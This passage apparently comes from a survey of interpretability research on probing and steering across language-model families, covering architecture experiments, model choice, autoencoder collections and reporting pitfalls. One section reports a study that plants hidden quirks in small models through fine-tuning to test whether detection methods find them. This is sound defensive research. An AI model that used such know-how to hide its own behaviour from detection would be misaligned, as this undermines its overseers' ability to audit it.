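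Billa found that steering raised the target word's probability more in larger Pythia models, though not steadily. Across five sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rise was 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037, so the whole gain came with the first step up in size. Billa also reports that the number of steerable concepts grew from five to nine out of 23, but "steerable" here means that the logit lens could read the concept well enough, not that steering changed it. Billa used vectors in raw units and measured the effect as a probability, two choices that also helped produce the false trend in Qwen3.

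These results don't show that steerability consistently rises or falls with model size. A fixed raw strength can create a rise or a decline, depending on how the norms change within a family. The decline in Llama 2 was found for one behaviour in three models, and the equal peaks in Llama 3 suggest that it would disappear in a search over strengths. The OLMo result is the best remaining evidence for a real decline. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier work that larger models are not necessarily more steerable.

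Relative strength makes such comparisons fairer. Xenos and colleagues test the same relative strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, in all their models. But Wu and colleagues caution that equal relative strengths may still affect models differently, since one model's later layers may respond more than another's to the same rotation of the residual stream.

### What recurs across families

The most widely shared findings are that the directions exist and that the output matrix can decode answers only in late layers. Every model in the audit had a linear geographic readout and concept vectors with a significant effect, and the language direction worked in all four families. Billa found that the logit lens recovered almost no correct answers in the first 70% to 80% of the layers of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The same was true of Mamba and RWKV, which do not use ordinary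 attention.

The relative difficulty of concepts also seems to be similar across models. The better the logit lens could read a concept in Gemma-2-2B, the better steering tended to work for it in Llama-3.1-8B, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Concepts such as continents were easy to steer in both models, while odd and even numbers were hard. Some of this agreement is trivial, because many concepts scored near zero in every model.

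Settings carry over between models much less well. The best layer to steer depends on the model and the goal. To make Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B write "Paris" instead of "London", Billa had to steer at layer 22 of 26 and layer 13 of 16, respectively, and steering at the middle layer had no effect. In Llama 2, steering affected refusal most at about 40% of the depth. Choosing a particular word may need a late layer, where the vector acts almost directly on the output, while a change in behaviour needs some later layers to produce it.

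Other findings have so far held only or mainly in particular families. DoLa's gain is clear only in Llama 1, and bell-shaped neurons are scarce among the best-tuned number neurons mainly in Qwen. Even a method that works in two families may work for different reasons in each. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares function vectors with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.82, while four others had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, but three comparison vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, and a random one had an effect of 0.18. Testing only the right vector would have made the method look successful in both models.

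## Experiments that vary architecture or training

Some experiments control more variables than comparisons of released model families can. Researchers intervene on one part of a model, retrain the same design with a single change, or train the same behaviour into models using several methods.

### Grouped-query attention and concentrated circuits

A circuit is a set of model parts that together perform a task. Venkatesh concluded in *Architecture, Not Scale* (May 2026) that grouped-query attention makes circuits more concentrated. The study compares three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, with three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values.

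Each model performed three tasks. In the names task, it had to complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". In the repetition task, it saw random tokens and had to predict what followed one of them the last time it appeared. The third task was recalling simple facts. Venkatesh switched off attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the performance:

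| Model | Names | Repetition | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The paper is inconsistent about the value for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which its text gives as eight heads instead of one. The Pythia counts depend heavily on the questions used. On the larger set of facts that Pythia-6.9B itself knew, the count fell from 93 to 4.

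Attention type varies only between the Pythia and Qwen families, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from the effects of other differences between them. Venkatesh acknowledges that the data, tokenizer and training recipe also differ, and that a proper test would require training matched models with and without grouped-query attention. The prompts for facts differed too, with plain sentences for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen.

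The way heads are counted is also a problem. The intervention appears to zero value vectors, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B six query heads share each value vector. Six ablations in that model can therefore disable up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Counted by query heads, Qwen has no clear advantage on the repetition task, although the gap on facts remains.

That remaining gap may not reflect a circuit for facts. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer, and switching off that layer's attention removed 97% and 93% of the accuracy. Ablating attention so early could disable the model in general. Venkatesh's control ablations did no harm, but they were in other layers, so they can't rule this out. A better control would be to measure how well the model predicts ordinary text after the same ablation.

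### How recurrent layers build the query

Intervening inside a single model avoids confusing the effects of architecture with those of model family. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, November 2026) uses such interventions to test what the recurrent layers (also called linear-attention layers) of a hybrid model contribute when it looks up information in its prompt. The model reads eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and then has to give the value of one key.

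Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers in a repeating pattern of three recurrent layers and one attention layer. They first cut the model off after each layer in turn and read its answer there. Accuracy stayed at chance until the truncated model included layer 19 (counting from 0), an attention layer.

They then transplanted activations between two prompts with the same dictionary. Suppose prompt A asks about "banana" and prompt B asks about "ginger". They recorded the outputs of recurrent layers 16 to 18 at the last token of A and substituted them for the corresponding outputs in B. In 99% of pairs, the model then answered B with the value for "banana" instead of "ginger", and the attention of layer 19 moved to the "banana" entry. Transplanting any other block of recurrent layers never changed the answer.

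The recurrent layers could affect either layer 19's query or the keys of the dictionary entries. When Zeng and colleagues computed the query without layers 16 to 18 but kept the original keys, layer 19 selected the right entry in only about half of the prompts. When they computed the keys without those layers but kept the original query, it selected the right entry every time. The recurrent layers therefore determine what the attention layer looks up.

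Removing layers 16 to 18 entirely would have hidden this. With them removed, accuracy on the main prompt format stayed at 100%, even though layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, because later attention layers recovered the answer.

When Zeng and colleagues copied the recurrent memory of layers 16 to 18 from A to B just before the last token, the answer changed in 99% of cases. Copying the last token's residual stream into the input of layer 16 never changed it. A probe on the last token's residual stream could therefore fail before layer 16 even though the model already holds the queried key in its recurrent memory. Studies of hybrid models should probe both that memory and the residual stream just after each recurrent block.

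Intervening on one layer at a time can also miss the effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting layer 16, 17 or 18 alone never changed the answer, but transplanting all three almost always did. In the one-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.0, IBM's hybrid family, transplanting a single layer changed the answer in 93% of cases.

Granite uses a different kind of recurrent layer, called Mamba-2. To test whether the two families perform the same step, Zeng and colleagues replaced the relevant blocks of the seven-billion-parameter Granite with the block from Qwen3.5-9B. They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' activations but left all the weights unchanged. With the inserted block, Granite answered 94% of the questions correctly, compared with none when they removed its blocks and 18% when they switched off the recurrent part of the inserted block. The reverse swap was much less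 successful, with a shortened Qwen model scoring 46%, compared with 75% when intact and 35% with no replacement.

This makes Yap's explanation of steering in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B more plausible, because recurrent layers can evidently carry a decision from the prompt to the answer. However, looking up a word in a list is much simpler than choosing whether to act or ask for help, and nobody has repeated the transplant for that choice.

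### Mixing weights in attention residuals

Attention residuals, the design used in Kimi K3, give weights to earlier outputs, and software can display these weights. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether they show where information comes from, using two Qwen3-style models with 0.6 billion parameters. One model learned these weights during training, while the other was an ordinary model loaded into the same software, with a fixed rule supplying the weights.

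The fixed rule gives the current partial sum a share of e³ / (S − 1 + e³), where S is the number of available sources. With five sources, this is 20.1 / 24.1, or 83%, regardless of the input text. The display therefore contains no information about how the model works, even though it looks orderly.

For the trained model, Javadov set the weight of one source to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell on a lookup task:

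| Source | Part that receives it | Average weight | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Feed-forward | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Current partial sum | Feed-forward | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Current partial sum | Attention | 0.34 | 2.44 |
| Older finished blocks | Attention | 0.37 | 1.89 |
| Most recent finished block | Attention | 0.10 | 0.02 |

In the feed-forward parts, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current sum but five times its effect. In the attention parts, the most recent finished block had a tenth of the weight and no detectable effect. A large weight is therefore a poor guide to which source a researcher should probe or steer.

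Nearly all of the embedding's effect came from the first third of the layers, where there are few sources. When there are only two, removing the embedding leaves only the partial sum, so some of the damage may come from how drastic the intervention is at that depth. Javadov also tested only one model of each kind, and both answered little more than half of the four-choice questions correctly. Kimi K3 may use its sources quite differently.

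### Models with several residual streams

No published study appears to have tested steering vectors on a model with several residual streams. The closest evidence for a large model comes from *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measured and edited the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Each attention or feed-forward part reads mostly from about two streams. Zhao, Li and colleagues calculated this number as 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²), where each p is one stream's share of the total weight. For example, shares of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 count as 1.7 streams. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. At a given site, most tokens had the same dominant stream. Streams 0 and 1 dominated most reading in the first half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 did in the second half. The streams also held different vectors, with an average cosine similarity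 of about 0.40 after the first layer.

The streams exchange information mainly in the first half of the model. Switching off the exchange in layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity by 1.9%, compared with 41% for layers 0 to 21. An easily tested implication is that a steering vector added to one stream late in the model should stay mostly in that stream, and its direct effect should depend on how much the later layers read from that stream.

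A stream with a small weight can still affect performance. When Zhao and colleagues let each part write only to its two most heavily weighted streams, the score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 95.8% to 58.2%, but the score on MMLU hardly changed.

Smaller models can organise their streams differently. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied four-stream models with up to about 360 million parameters and found that one stream dominated reading and writing in most layers. They also trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes all four streams with one shared set of features, and found that most of the features belonged to the dominant stream from layer 4 onward. A probe on that stream alone might work well in these models, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash has no equivalent stream.

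Alimaskina and colleagues then retrained the models so that the streams, which normally start as identical copies of the embedding, started with slightly different learned scales. This made the streams' norms more even and lowered the medium-sized model's perplexity on web text from 26.2 to 25.7. The dominance of one stream thus depends partly on how training starts.

The streams' training objectives also affect how similar they are. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) added extra streams to the encoder ModernBERT and trained it to search documents both by exact words and by meaning. The streams stayed very similar throughout the model when both objectives used all the final streams, but when each objective had its own, streams with different objectives grew apart in the last layers.

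### One planted behaviour, seven training methods

To test whether a method can uncover hidden behaviour, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They usually fine-tune an existing model to show some unusual behaviour, or quirk, and call the result a model organism. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, July 2026) examined how much the outcome of such a test depends on the fine-tuning.

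The study uses 61 model organisms built from OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. Each has one of three harmless quirks. It repeats false facts about baking cakes, favours Italian food, or brings up submarines in military contexts. Six of the seven training methods add the quirk after the model's normal training. These methods use preference pairs, example conversations, or documents that mention the quirk indirectly, either alone or mixed half and half with unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, places the quirk among the ordinary examples of OLMo's preference training, where it affects less than 2.5% of 378,301 examples. Integrated training is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

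A quirk that appears more often may be easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On prompts that should trigger the quirk, the rates were roughly 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. With a few exceptions, each model's rate was within six percentage points of the rate for the integrated version with the same quirk. On other prompts, the quirks almost never appeared.

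They also checked whether another language model could guess the quirk from ordinary outputs. It often could do so for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the main results exclude those models and the matching Gemma models.

The main tests compared each model organism's activations with those of a reference model. One method applied an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, to the difference on unrelated prompts. For steering, the researchers added the average difference to the residual stream while the model answered unrelated prompts, then used another language model to guess the quirk from the answers. They also applied the logit lens to the average difference and measured the probability assigned to words related to the quirk. A fourth method, the Jacobian lens, works like the logit lens but corrects for changes in format between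 layers.

The scores varied widely among models that showed the same quirk equally often. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores for almost every quirk on both base models. Otherwise, the order of the training methods depended on the quirk, the detection method and the base model. For example, the integrated Italian-food model ranked differently under the logit lens than under oracles and steering.

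Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 students, which learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of a teacher built on the other base model. The quirks were much harder to find in these students:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
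| Imitating a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

One proposed explanation is that the usual fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that the detection methods pick up. A student model is trained only on answers in its teacher's normal style, so it doesn't inherit those traces.

Adding unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Submarine models trained on synthetic conversations were harder to read with steering and the logit lens than those trained on adapted real ones. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but this check used only the cake quirk, which was hard to detect anyway, so there was little room for variation.

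The low scores for integrated training may be partly due to the choice of reference model. If the reference is the checkpoint where a model's training began, an integrated model differs from it by all of its preference training, and the quirk is only a small part of that difference. This can't be the full explanation, because students of preference-trained teachers started from a finished model and scored just as badly.

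These results weaken any conclusion drawn from one fine-tuned test model, because the score depends on the training recipe as well as the detection method. For example, a new method might find a quirk in 80% of trials on a model trained on documents, but in only 10% on a model that learned the quirk another way and shows it equally often. The 80% result would therefore be weak evidence of how well the method detects behaviour that arose during ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models from several recipes that show the behaviour at matched rates. They did not test sophisticated behaviours such as deception, for which they note that models with one billion parameters are probably too small.

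### What recurs when the same architecture is retrained

Training starts from random weights, so even two copies of one architecture trained on the same data can differ. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared nine copies each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott looked for attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token, using sentences from ten English stories and 16 checkpoints from each copy.

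These heads appeared at around step 1,000, or about two billion tokens, in models of every size, though in larger models they appeared slightly earlier and became stronger. Across training, the curves for copies of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and curves for different sizes averaged 0.95. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly.

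The heads' positions were less consistent across copies. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. The model has six layers, so a shift of one layer is 17% of its depth. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because the heads in a layer are architecturally identical.

Trott proposes five ways in which a finding might carry over from one model to another:

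| Axis | What two models would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | A part that does the same job |
| Developmental | The point in training when the part appears |
| Positional | Its layer or relative depth |
| Relational | Its connections to other parts |
| Configurational | Its geometry among the weights or activations |

Distinguishing positional claims from configurational ones helps with probes and steering vectors. The claim that truth can be read halfway through a model is positional, while the claim that one model's truth direction works in another is configurational, and either can hold without the other. Trott's experiment covers only timing and position. It measured where heads attend and did not test whether they serve the same function.

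Changing the training data can also strengthen or weaken a component without changing its function. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) changed the training data of a 14-million-parameter model to strengthen or weaken its induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The heads responded to different degrees, but all remained induction heads.

### From small models to large ones

Retraining a small model takes little compute, so researchers can do it many times to test whether a single change has an effect. Small models can also provide directions worth trying in a larger model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M without retraining them, and the probes worked reasonably well on most datasets. They did poorly on code and language data until the researchers refitted them. This result is encouraging,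 but both models belong to the same family, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is about 1,800 times as large as Pythia-160M.

Experiments on a small model can't establish how a large one is organised. Small models have a single dominant stream, whereas the dominant stream changes in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This difference might come from size, but DeepSeek also trained its model on more than 32 trillion tokens with a different recipe.

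The Qwen3.5 family gives a cleaner comparison, because Zeng and colleagues repeated their transplant in six of its models. In the four models with up to nine billion parameters, transplanting one recurrent block redirected between 70% and 100% of answers. In the 27-billion-parameter model, no single block could do so, but transplanting five blocks together redirected 98%. The recurrent layers still built the query, but more of them contributed. A researcher who tried only single-block transplants on the larger model might have wrongly concluded that the mechanism was absent.

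## How studies choose their models

Few researchers can train custom models for each study or run dozens of released ones, so most probing and steering studies use a handful of checkpoints, often the same ones. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (July 2026), which examines which activations make the best steering vectors, uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, all from 2024. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (September 2026) uses the first two and calls them "widely adopted". *Topological Steering* (September 2026) uses the Llama model by default and also supports Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.

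### Memory and cost

A parameter stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so a model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 GB of memory before it processes any text. A model of this size fits easily on one research-grade graphics card. *Topological Steering* ran every experiment on a single 40 GB card, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* used one with 48 GB. A 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 GB, so it fits on neither card without compression.

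Mixture-of-experts models save computation but not memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about three billion parameters for each token, but all 30 billion have to be in memory, which takes about 60 GB. Even at 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would need about 142 GB.

Recorded activations also take up space. Running 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens through Llama-3.1-8B produces about 262 GB if the researcher saves the residual stream after every layer at every token. Saving it only at the last token of each prompt reduces this to 2.6 GB.

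### Nanda's advice and the Qwen3 family

In September 2025, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, recommended Qwen3 to newcomers as "a good default model family" because each model can answer with or without a reasoning stage, the family has a good range of sizes, and most of its models are dense. He considered Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 decent non-reasoning models, and had heard bad things about gpt-oss and Llama 4.

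No equally specific advice seems to have replaced this, but it applies less well to the next generation, Qwen3.5. Those models also come in many sizes, but only a quarter of their layers have attention patterns to study. Qwen3 is still a sensible default for questions about ordinary transformers. Many researchers have not followed the advice, though, and the three studies above all chose the older Qwen2.5.

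### Sizes, versions and training checkpoints

A dense model simplifies the analysis because a difference between two activations can't come from a router's choice of experts.

Researchers use models of several sizes to test whether an effect depends on scale, and pairs of base and instruction-tuned models to test what post-training changed. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* does both with twelve checkpoints, covering base and tuned versions of two sizes from each of three families. Comparing base and tuned versions isolates the cause of a difference better than comparing sizes, because both versions have the same architecture and pretraining. The two Llama sizes also differ in release, with the smaller model from 3.2 and the larger from 3.1. Pythia is better suited to questions about size because EleutherAI trained all the main sizes on the same data in the same order.

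Studies of when a direction or attention head forms need intermediate checkpoints, which mostly limits the choice to Pythia and OLMo. Trott also needed copies of the same model trained from different random starting weights, which even fewer families offer.

### Comparability with earlier papers

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses only Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, citing comparability with two earlier steering papers. This makes sense for a study meant to explain why steering failed in those papers, because a newer model might not fail in the same cases.

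The argument is weaker for a new benchmark. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (March 2026), a set of stress tests for steering methods, covers three Llama 2 models, two first-generation Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B. Its behavioural datasets also follow earlier steering work. Its results are therefore easy to compare with older ones, but they don't show how the methods perform on models released since 2024.

### Licences and location

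There is little evidence on how much licences matter. A probing study usually publishes only measurements, so a restrictive licence should affect it less than it affects a study that releases a modified checkpoint.

The best available figures come from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), which counted model families in 157,446 scientific papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that used several families, Mistral's share fell from 20.6% in 2024 to 12.1% in 2026. Mistral has released several models under permissive licences, so such a licence is evidently not enough to keep a family popular.

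Location is more clearly associated with model choice. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, about 37% of those with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China. These figures are adjusted for other factors, but they can't separate the effects of language, cost and local support.

### Ready-made sparse autoencoders

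A sparse autoencoder works for one site in one checkpoint, so covering a whole model takes many of them. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, and for most of the models it uses two settings for how many features may be active at once. By the layer counts in its report, this comes to 544 autoencoders. A research group that can't train that many has to choose a model whose autoencoders somebody else has already trained.

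This also affects studies that don't need autoencoders. Yang and colleagues needed a public list of autoencoder features for their target concepts and tested only Gemma 2 models, although a mean-difference vector doesn't require an autoencoder.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare four existing collections with their own, called Qwen3-Instruct SAE:

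| Collection | Models | Sites | Layers | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention output, feed-forward output | All | SlimPajama (public) |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Same three | All, but only three in the 27B model | Google's own |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Same three | All | Google's own |
| Qwen-Scope | Five dense and two mixture-of-experts models from Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | All | Alibaba's own |
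| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Tuned Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B | Same three; residual stream only in the 8B | All in the 1.7B and 4B; first nine in the 8B | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

The first three collections also include transcoders, which predict a feed-forward part's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. Transcoders help researchers trace how one feature produces another. *Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual stream, so researchers can use it to tell that a feature appeared between two layers, but not whether the attention or the feed-forward part added it.

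All seven models in *Qwen-Scope* except Qwen3.5-27B are base models. A researcher who studies refusal or sycophancy in another tuned Qwen model would have to use autoencoders trained on its base version, and should first check how well they reconstruct the tuned model's activations.

He and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training on tuned models, but they ran educational web pages through those models rather than conversations, so features specific to dialogue may have been rare in the training data. They did find a refusal feature in Qwen3-4B. On a mixed set of prompts, steering with it raised refusals of unsafe requests from 76% to 93%, but also raised refusals of safe ones from 0.8% to 28.5%.

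That experiment can't yet be repeated on the 8B model with their autoencoders. The useful refusal features were at layer 18 of 28 in the 1.7B model and layer 19 of 36 in the 4B model (counting from 0), but the autoencoders for the 8B model stop at layer 8 of 36. The paper promises the code and weights "in the coming months", so anyone planning to use the collection needs to check what is available.

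None of the five collections covers OLMo, Pythia, gpt-oss, DeepSeek or Kimi. Researchers who want both a large public set of autoencoders and a model's full training history may have to train the autoencoders themselves.

### How concentrated the research is

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that the vast majority of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks has covered just three model families: convolutional image models, text models based on BERT and text models based on GPT. Llama, Qwen and Gemma would all fall into the last group, because the families are defined by broad design rather than by developer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another review, lists the restriction to one family of models among the reasons the field has had few applications outside research.

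Nobody appears to have published a count of the models used in probing or steering papers, but three counts of related literature provide partial evidence.

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in language models, published up to July 2025. 30% of the results came from BERT, and 62% came from four models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT). Only 13% of the studies compared models that read in both directions with models that read only from left to right. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's dominance to its early release, its strong performance and its suitability for many questions. They also see a recent move towards a broader selection of models.

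*Modelpedia* (2026) used a language model to extract 1,026 findings about existing models from papers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 papers, most findings were based on one model and one dataset, although one finding covered 19 models. Llama, GPT and Mistral were the most studied language-model families.

The ranking of families in *Modelpedia* is less reliable than the finding about single models, because the software first selected papers by keyword. A paper needed eight points to be selected and could earn up to seven from well-known model names in its abstract and reviews, which favoured papers about models already on the keyword list. The count also covers all kinds of research on models, including work on image models and studies that looked only at outputs.

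Dunivin's count is the most recent, but it covers every scientific field and includes papers that used a model as a research tool as well as papers that studied one. It leaves out help with the work itself, such as drafting text or searching the literature. These are the shares for the first half of 2026:

| Family | Papers using one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
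| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Probing and steering studies seem to have different preferences. Gemma is one of their three usual choices, while DeepSeek's large models rarely appear in them. Memory requirements and the availability of autoencoders would explain both differences. Dunivin counted model families rather than versions, so we also can't tell from the figures how many of the Qwen papers still used Qwen2.5.

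### The case for sharing a few models

When several groups study the same checkpoint, one group's measurements can explain another's results. For example, Bhandari and Wade's residual norms could explain Presa and Oliveira's steering coefficients only because both pairs of researchers used the same two checkpoints.

Shared models also make results easier to check. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study of what determines whether a model outputs a fact it has learned or a false statement from the prompt. It used the same two models as the original study, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and added Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the original code needed significant changes, but the first two models' parameters were the same, so any difference in their results could only have come from the method.

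In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) defend the close study of single models with an analogy from neuroscience. Decades of research on one patient, H.M., showed that the hippocampus is needed to form lasting memories, a fact that averages over many patients had obscured. In their account, researchers can draw hypotheses from single cases and use group studies to test how general those hypotheses are. They also object to dropping a model as soon as a stronger one appears, because millions of people may still be using the older one.

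A weakness of the analogy is that findings from H.M. applied to other people because human brains share the same basic anatomy, whereas Llama-3.1-8B and Kimi K3 have different kinds of residual stream. Biecek and colleagues also say that the induction heads found in GPT-2 remain relevant to understanding GPT-4, but outside researchers can't check this because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's parameters.

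### The case against

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that when nearly all studies use transformers, researchers can't tell whether a finding is specific to a model or general. Several well-known methods have failed on model families other than the ones their developers used.

Using three families instead of one only partly solves this. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B are all dense transformers of similar size with attention in every layer and a single additive stream. Gemma 2 differs in some ways, such as its extra normalization, but none of the three has experts, recurrent layers or parallel streams. If a steering effect appears in all three, it probably doesn't depend on one company's training data, but it could still depend on the design they share.

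The models researchers study are also older than the ones they use as tools. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* uses GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, to interpret the effects of steering on two models from 2024. In the same month, *Modelpedia* extracted its findings with Qwen3.8-27B, while steering researchers were still working on Qwen2.5. The age gap matters a great deal for claims about current systems, many of which have a different internal layout, though it matters little for questions about dense transformers in general.

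One compromise is to study one model in depth and then repeat the central test on others. Billa ran the first four experiments on Gemma-2-2B and then a replication on five more models, including the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV. This takes much less work than running every experiment on every model, and the replication is more informative than one on five similar transformers because Mamba and RWKV have unusual designs.

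### Which models suit which question

| Research question | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| How does a mechanism work in detail? | One small dense model with public autoencoders, such as Gemma-2-2B |
| Does a published result hold? | The original checkpoint first, then a newer one |
| Does an effect depend on size? | Several sizes trained on the same data, as in Pythia; Qwen3 for stronger models |
| What did post-training change? | Base and tuned versions of the same model; OLMo 2 for separate stages |
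| When did a direction or attention head form? | Pythia or OLMo, with their intermediate checkpoints |
| Does a result hold across designs? | A dense transformer, a mixture-of-experts model and a hybrid |
| What does one architectural feature cause? | Models trained specially to differ only in that feature |
| How do current large models work? | Those models themselves, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Kimi K3 |

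The only model needed to develop a monitor or steering vector for one product is the exact checkpoint that the product runs. Results from other models can suggest which layers and steering strengths to try first.

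## What studies report about their models

To repeat a probing or steering experiment, a researcher needs the same parameters, input tokens, site and arithmetic, and for steering, a vector with the same norm. Most mismatches cause no error message because the code still returns a vector with the expected number of dimensions, so the researcher may attribute the different result to the model.

### The checkpoint and the prompt

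A model's name can leave its version unclear. "Llama-3.1-8B" is a base model, and Meta adds "Instruct" to the name of the tuned one. In Alibaba's Qwen3 series, "Qwen3-8B" is the tuned model, and the base model has "Base" added to its name. A paper that compares "Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B" may therefore compare a base model with a tuned one. Developers can also replace a model's files without changing its name, so the snapshot hash is the safest identifier.

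Tuned models are meant to be used with a chat template, which is fixed text that marks whose turn it is to speak. The template changes which token comes last in the prompt. The last token of "Is Paris in France?" is normally the question mark, but once the template is added, it is usually part of the marker that opens the model's turn. A probe trained at one of these positions may fail at the other. Even a few ordinary words can matter, as did the short question that Poulis and colleagues put before their statements.

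Many templates also contain the beginning-of-text marker, and the tokenizer may add a second one by default. A researcher who then drops only the first token still has a marker in the data. Defaults can change between software versions. Version 2.9.0 of TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and changing activations, stopped adding a first token by default for the Bloom models, according to the release notes copied in Safety's *Transformer-lens*.

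### What "layer 16" can mean

Take a model with 32 layers, or blocks, which code normally numbers from 0 to 31. Most researchers load such models with Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face. For each token, it can return a list of 33 vectors. According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, entry 0 in this list is the embedding, and the output of block i is entry i + 1. "Layer 16" can then refer to three different vectors:

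| What a paper may mean by "layer 16" | Vector | Layers that have already added to it |
|---|---|---|
| Input of the sixteenth layer, counting from 1 | Input of block 15 | 15 |
| Entry 16 in the Transformers list | Output of block 15 | 16 |
| Input of block 16 | Output of block 15 | 16 |
| Output of block 16 | Output of block 16 | 17 |

A shift of one layer hardly matters for most probes in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, where neighbouring layers are very similar. It matters much more when a result depends on a single layer, as it did on layer 19 in the lookup task that Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B. In steering, a researcher might compute a vector from entry 16 and then add it to the output of block 16, one layer later than intended.

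The same site name can also refer to different places in different model families. In TransformerLens, the names for the inputs to attention normally refer to the residual stream before normalization. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, they refer to the stream after attention in OLMo 2, which normalizes elsewhere in the layer. A researcher who runs the same code on Llama and OLMo 2 may therefore compare two different sites.

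### Software for reading and changing activations

TransformerLens traditionally rewrote every model in a common form so researchers could use the same code on all of them. Each rewrite had to reproduce features specific to its model family, such as the scaled embeddings in Gemma or the capped attention scores in Gemma 2. An error in one rewrite affects only one family, so it can look like a real difference between families. For example, TransformerLens' *Releases* records that version 2.8.1 corrected the rotary base, a setting for how attention encodes token positions, in the Llama 3.1 models.

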